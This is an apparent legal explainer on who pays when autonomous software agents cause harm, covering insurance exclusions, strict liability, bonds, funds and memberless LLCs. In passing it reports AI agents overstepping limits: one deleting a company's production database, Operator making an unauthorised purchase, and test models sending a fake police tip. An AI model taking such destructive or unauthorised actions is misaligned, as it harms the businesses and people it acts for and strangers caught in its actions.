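Railway recovered the data. At the time of the incident, customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion command from a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's explanation as an admission of some fault. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee said that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. The documentation would help Railway argue that it had warned its customers, but PocketOS could use the earlier loss as evidence that the warning did not work.

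If PocketOS sued, a court would start with the terms the company had accepted from Cursor and Railway. If those were the usual "as is" terms, PocketOS could recover little even with a good case on the facts. It would also have to answer for storing a powerful token where the program could find it and for having no recent backup elsewhere, although it had relied on a feature that Railway called a backup. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The recovery of the data removed most of the potential claim, but not the cost of the disruption.

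The rental businesses' contracts with PocketOS may cap what it owes them, but they probably have no contracts with Cursor or Railway for this service. Neither company's terms would bind them, so they could sue in negligence like the company in the running case. But they lost bookings and working time, which courts tend to treat as purely economic loss, so they might face fewer contractual obstacles than PocketOS and still recover less.

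Railway's rescue also did not entitle other customers to the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had erased data inside a database asked for it. Railway's staff replied that the cases were very different because the PocketOS command had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps its own copies to guard against volume deletion.

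### Insurance in 2026

Much of the money in a case like this would come from insurers. A developer who owes $320,000 may be unable to pay it right away, but may have a liability policy that covers it. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses if they covered similar losses from other causes. Insurers call this "silent AI".

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The other two each exclude only part of this. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions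 for Generative AI Exposures*, all three define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content, including code.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far these exclusions reach. Suppose the bot in the running case only counts votes and merges the winner, but the contributor used an AI coding tool to write the fatal change. The bot is not generative AI, but an insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI because of the coding tool.

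The exclusion may matter less to the running case than it appears, because ISO's standard general liability form probably would not have covered the deleted database anyway. Since the early 2000s, the form has not treated electronic data as tangible property. The operator or developer would more likely need cyber insurance or "tech E&O", which covers technology companies for mistakes in their products and services. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for now, but reports that some tech E&O insurers are refusing to cover AI errors. The insurer Berkley has gone furthest, with an "absolute" exclusion for almost any use of AI, which it wrote for policies covering professional mistakes and directors' liability.

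Nobody knows yet how widely insurers will use these exclusions. In September, Rosanes (2026) found in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In a survey in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. This seems to conflict with Doyle's statement, but the survey counts professionals who know of a loss, and many losses never become claims.

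Insurers have reason to be cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $400,000 loss. It expects about ten claims a year, or $4 million. If the failures are unrelated, the total will rarely reach twice that. But if all 1,000 businesses run the same model and one faulty update causes the loss at all of them, the insurer could pay nothing for decades and then $400 million at once. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying that much in one year.

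Dedicated AI cover exists, but Fenwick calls it early and not yet widely adopted. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk information to insurers, says most businesses have not bought any (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Insurers that do cover AI may ask more questions before agreeing, charge more or set a higher deductible. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor wants to monitor every software agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. This could suit the business in version B, but a hobbyist is unlikely to pay for it unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

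The company that lost its database might do better to claim on its own cyber policy, if it has one that covers the deletion. With a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay up to $375,000 without anyone having to find the operator or prove carelessness. The insurer could then take over the company's claim and pursue the developer, under the same rules on fault and dividing the loss.

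## Proposed rules for harms no one answers for

If the company in the running case has no cyber insurance of its own, existing law could leave it bearing the whole $400,000. This could happen because everyone involved took reasonable care, because the proof that someone was careless is on a server the company cannot search, or because the person at fault is anonymous, abroad or broke. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed rules for all of these situations, but a rule that helps in one often doesn't help in another.

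### Relying on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks would rely on existing liability law rather than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. According to Stanciuc, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report such incidents and fix any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not.

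The best argument for this position is that judges can apply negligence law to programs no one had imagined when courts developed it, while a statute has to define in advance what it covers, which is hard. ChaosBot, for example, might fall outside California's AB 316 but inside the AI LEAD Act, because the two define artificial intelligence differently. A judge hearing a negligence claim would not have to decide whether ChaosBot was artificial intelligence.

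*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that would "clarify and reinforce the common law", the law that judges develop case by case, to govern AI. It would also set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can do much of the regulating while Washington is gridlocked. He earns his living from such lawsuits, but he is also one of the people who would have to make this approach work.

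Bessent defends a less strict rule than the one he described to Congress. He said creators should be liable for what they build, which is strict liability, since negligence law usually excuses a creator who took reasonable care.

Existing law is also unsettled. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for the acts of rogue agents or how careful their developers must be, and courts may take years to set them. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that makers of self-driving vehicles avoided liability in most cases. In August 2025, an American jury held Tesla liable for the first time for a crash involving its Autopilot, six years after the crash.

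Supporters can fairly reply that a new statute would also lead to years of argument over its meaning. More lawsuits should also clarify what reasonable care requires. But even many precedents will not help someone harmed by people who took that care.

### A European attempt to make fault easier to prove

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims who had a good claim but could not prove it. If, in version B, the company had sued the business in Germany, it would have had to show that the business breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a duty to monitor the bot, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the bot did, and that the bot's command caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the command, unless the business proved otherwise.

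For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a court could also have ordered the defendant to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach if the defendant refused. For other systems, the presumption about causation would have applied only if the court considered proof excessively difficult. People who used AI for personal purposes would have had more protection, though perhaps not the hobbyist in version A, because the presumption could still have applied to someone who materially interfered with how the system operated.

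Unlike the new product liability rules, the proposal did not exclude companies or professional data. Each country's law would determine which losses count.

Industry groups objected that the proposed Directive overlapped with the product liability rules and with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Supporters replied that 27 countries would now solve the same problem in different ways. They were probably right, but even under the Directive a careful operator would have owed nothing, because liability still required fault.

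### Strict liability

A rule of strict liability would make someone pay even if no one was careless. The law already has such rules for a few unusual dangers. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is traditionally liable without fault only if they knew the dog was dangerous, for instance because it had bitten someone before. Like dogs, software agents are common and mostly harmless. If the law treated them the same way, the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun would have been strictly liable for any further attack during the six days they left it running after the first.

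American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Software agents may meet the first condition if they control machinery, but if a bot deletes data, the parties would again argue over whether lost data count as physical damage. The second condition is getting harder to meet as banks, shops and airlines adopt these programs.

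Strict liability can also affect whether someone runs a program at all. Suppose the business in version B has taken every reasonable precaution, and the bot still has a 1% chance each year of destroying $400,000 worth of a stranger's data. The expected harm is $4,000 a year, which is more than the bot makes if it earns $3,000 a year. Under negligence law, the business keeps the $3,000 and has no financial reason to stop. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $1,000 a year and would switch the bot off. If the bot earned $50,000 a year, the business would keep running it and compensate any victims out of the profit.

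Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous activities. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer skipped a particular precaution, such as a standard test, but it is much less able to judge whether the developer should have delayed the model or done more safety research. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, who knows the model best and would pay for a mistake.

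Weil also addresses harm too large for any company to cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 million. Weil would make up the difference by adding punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If the same fault had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, an extra $900 million in damages for that accident would add the missing $90 million of expected liability.

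That would be very hard in practice. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and the award would look absurdly large next to the injury. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A punitive award of $900 million for a $400,000 loss would be 2,250 times the compensation.

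Others would limit strict liability to the worst cases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm those models cause. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety. It also objects that these companies use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Both points also apply to small harms, but the bill would not help the company in the running case, because a $400,000 loss with no injuries is not a catastrophe.

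### The CLAIM Act

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, would exempt developers with reasonable safeguards.

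Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If the bot in the running case used a commercial model, the company could sue a developer with money and would not need to find a careless employee. The developer would probably argue that strangers' code, not the model, had caused the deletion.

Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability under current law. That is not an objection to a statute imposing it, and if he is right, victims need one. But Calo also told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. If so, Trahan's approach would help mainly by compensating the victims of careful developers and discouraging programs that do more harm than good.

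Making developers pay for all the harm their programs cause could also discourage programs that do more good than harm. Suppose a program that finds tumours prevents $10 million of harm a year, causes $1 million of harm and earns its developer $600,000. Society is $9 million better off, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $400,000 a year and withdraw the program. The developer could instead raise the price, since hospitals should be willing to pay more for such a valuable program.

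Strict liability could especially harm open-source work, because volunteers who give code away can't raise prices to cover the added cost. Legislators could exempt volunteers, as the EU has done in its product liability rules, but then a business could build its program on free code and leave victims with no developer to sue. Axios raises a similar problem about a business that builds a software agent on an open model in the cloud. Drexel University law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the most advanced AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

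A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably. For a bot like ChaosBot, strict liability for the operator would make more sense. Whoever connected the bot to the internet would then pay for the harm it caused there, so the person who wrote the first version could publish it without fear of liability.

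### Strict liability without a defendant

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a court still has to order a particular person to pay. Under the Animals Act 1971, which covers dangerous animals in English law, a keeper who gives up ownership or possession of an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule for software would prevent the person who launched the bot from escaping liability by abandoning it. In version C, it might also make each of the 50 volunteers a keeper of the copy on their own server.

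Another possibility is to keep a second defendant in reserve, as the AI LEAD Act does with operators. An operator can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). But neither rule identifies an anonymous hobbyist or ensures that they can pay $400,000. If a free bot's operator has vanished and its developers are exempt, the victim may be no better off under strict liability than under negligence.

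### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond can compensate victims who never learn who ran the agent that harmed them. The operator, or the agent itself if it has its own wallet, would deposit the bond in a smart contract before the agent could act. Anyone the agent harmed would then claim against the bond. The smart contract cannot verify whether the agent deleted a database, for example, so a court or arbitrator would have to examine the evidence and instruct the contract how much to release. After a payout, the agent would have to stop until someone topped up the bond.

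If the bot has posted a $50,000 bond and the company proves its $400,000 loss, the company receives the whole bond, which covers 12.5% of the loss. It bears the other $350,000 unless it can find someone to sue. If the bot had also wiped a second company's $400,000 database that night, each company would receive $25,000.

A $400,000 bond would cover the first loss in full, but if the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, tying it up would cost $20,000 a year. A bot that earns $2,000 a month makes only $24,000 a year. Insurance is cheaper because many operators share the risk. If 100 operators each faced a 1% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss, each could pay $4,000 a year, plus a share of the insurer's costs, to cover the one loss expected among them each year.

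The main objection to both is that someone has to enforce them. The bot's volunteers could run it without a bond. Cloud companies and cryptocurrency exchanges could refuse to serve programs without cover, and a government could require them to refuse, but a volunteer with a computer at home doesn't need either service. A stranger like the company with the database also has no chance to check for a bond beforehand.

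Motor insurance is the obvious model, and Britain has adapted it to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. British motor insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays victims of uninsured drivers and, within limits, of drivers no one can trace.

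In 2020 the European Parliament proposed something similar for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would have needed insurance and been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The company's loss would have been within the €1 million limit, but a hobby bot probably would not have counted as high-risk.

These schemes rely on knowing who is insured. The police can identify a car by its number plate and stop it, but a program can copy itself to another country in seconds and may have no operator who would notice a fine. Compulsory insurance would therefore work best in version B, where the victim already has a business to sue. For the other versions, a fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau matters more than the insurance.

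### Compensation funds

A no-fault compensation fund would collect money from the industry and pay victims without deciding who was to blame. Haykel calls this a "net", as opposed to the "stick" of ordinary liability. The United States has had a program like this for vaccines since the 1980s. It uses a small tax on each dose to compensate people with certain injuries, usually without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

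A fund is attractive for software agents because even careful developers will sometimes cause harm. OpenAI's Operator paid $31.43 for eggs even though, as Haykel points out, OpenAI had designed safeguards against unauthorised purchases. A claim that small would not justify a lawsuit, but a fund could pay it on the basis of a short form and a bank statement.

The usual objection to a flat levy is that it gives developers less reason to be careful, because each pays for only a small part of the harm it causes. A fund can address this by charging developers with worse records more and by suing those who were careless. But careful companies would still be paying for harm caused by anonymous hobbyists who contribute nothing. They could reasonably object to this, although insured drivers already pay for harm caused by uninsured ones.

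Haykel also discusses a "carrot", in which developers receive immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosures. The immunity is meant to make companies more open about problems, since victims could not use the disclosures in court. This might prevent some accidents, but on its own it would take away the claims of people harmed in the others and give them nothing in exchange. Legislators who want to offer immunity should therefore combine it with a fund to compensate victims.

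### Matching the rule to the risk

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, argue that no single rule can work for every program, because people use programs in different ways. They divide the risks into three kinds and give each its own rule:

| Risk | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone delegates a task to a program that makes its own decisions | A trading program loses an investor over $20 million | The user who delegated the task |
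| People and a program work so closely that no one can separate their decisions | Journalists and their software wrongly accuse a company of wrongdoing | The members of the network, starting with the producer |
| Many programs interact without human involvement | Trading programs react to each other and crash a market | A fund that the industry pays for |

The rule for delegated tasks is vicarious liability for software. The user pays if the program does something that would breach a duty of care, even if no programmer could have foreseen or explained it. In version B, the business could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested and monitored the bot. Beckers and Teubner would also allow compensation beyond injury and property damage, so the company might not have to argue over whether its data were property.

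ChaosBot fits their rule for joint decisions better. Its operator gave it no task, and its acts came from contributors, voters and code together. Under this rule, a court would attribute the act to the whole group. The victim would normally sue the producer, who could then recover from the others according to how much each controlled the project and gained from it. No one made money from ChaosBot, so control would decide the shares. The person who ran the server could have stopped the program at any time and would probably owe much more than someone who had voted once.

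Beckers and Teubner illustrate the fund with the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Prosecutors charged one trader with placing fake orders that helped set it off, but other firms' programs, many of them similar, caused most of the damage by reacting to each other. Under their scheme, companies that make or use such programs would pay a small fee into a fund. A regulator would run the fund and could order firms to slow their programs. Victims could claim only if the programs had broken a legal duty, so the fund would not cover ordinary market losses.

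The scheme's weakness is that someone has to decide which rule applies. The business in version B would say that the decision was joint and that the producer should pay first. The producer would say that the business had delegated a task. The company would have to pay its lawyers while the two argued.

Beckers and Teubner reply that a uniform rule would be unfair, because operators who were always strictly liable would pay for risks that programmers, producers or a whole industry had created. Separate rules for each product would be no better, because lobbying might decide whether victims of cars had more protection than victims of hospital software. These are good reasons to divide the final cost by type of risk, but a court could still let the victim collect from the operator straight away. The operator could then recover the others' shares through contribution claims, as defendants already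 do.

### Giving software duties or personality

Beckers and Teubner's rule for delegated tasks also requires courts to give software a limited legal capacity, because vicarious liability depends on a wrong by someone else. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* similarly argues that software would need legal duties before its operator could be vicariously liable for a breach of them. Courts could instead pretend that a human had done what the program did, but that might hide important differences between people and programs. If a program had duties but no rights, its operator would still pay, so the program would not need its own money.

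In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider the much larger step of giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A victim could then have sued the robot itself. In version C, the company could have claimed the money in the bot's wallet without identifying any of the 50 volunteers.

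More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. Their main concern was that manufacturers would use it to avoid responsibility. Beckers and Teubner add that if many programs caused a loss together, the victim would have to find the responsible electronic person among them. Supporters can reply that companies are also artificial persons, and that the law could require an electronic person to hold money or insurance. But then the money protects the victim, and a bond provides that without making software a person. The European Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

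The Law Commission returned to the question of legal personality in 2025. It thought that personality might fill liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating a system's liabilities from its developer's. But it warned that developers could use the system to avoid liability themselves. Legislators would also have to decide which systems qualified, what rights they had and how they could hold money. The Commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify so radical a change, and it made no recommendation.

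### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that software can already get most of the benefits of legal personality through a limited liability company (LLC). He set out the method in articles from 2014 onwards:

1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. They adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires it to do whatever a particular program decides.
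3. They transfer money and other property to the company.
4. They resign as a member, which leaves the company with no members and the program in charge.

The program controls a company much as a human manager would, but only the company is a legal person. The company could own the program's wallet, rent its servers and be sued if the program deleted a database.

It's uncertain whether the last step works. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern points out that the statute lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and this rule is not among them, so the founder could remove it in advance. The lawyer Matthew Scherer and other critics reply that an operating agreement is an agreement of the members, and that legislators never meant one to remain in force without members. A founder could try to avoid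 the problem by setting up two LLCs and making each the only member of the other. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. English law is stricter, because a company there must have at least one human director.

The best argument for the method is that a lawsuit could reach the bot's earnings, which might otherwise sit in a wallet that no one admits to owning. But even if the method works, the company could have as little money as a DAO's legal wrapper, and the victim would then have to sue the founder for launching the bot carelessly.

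Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, warns in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by software would have their greatest advantage over human-run ones in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison does not deter a program. Registering a company would also give the program an identity, so people could do business with it without realising that no human was in charge. If one state tried to close the company down, it could move to another. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners.

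Criminals already use shell companies, and a program can break the law without registering a company. LoPucki's warning is still a good reason for caution, because a memberless company would have rights as well as debts. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects software agents to use contracts and courts as they pursue more complex goals, although they face significant legal obstacles to suing anyone. A company can sue in its own name, so Bayern's method could remove one of those obstacles.

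The American states that have banned legal personhood for AI may not have blocked Bayern's method. A founder who used it in Idaho, for example, would be asking the state to recognise an ordinary LLC, not an AI system. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers. But a founder in Ohio could register the company in another state, whose law would usually govern how it was run.
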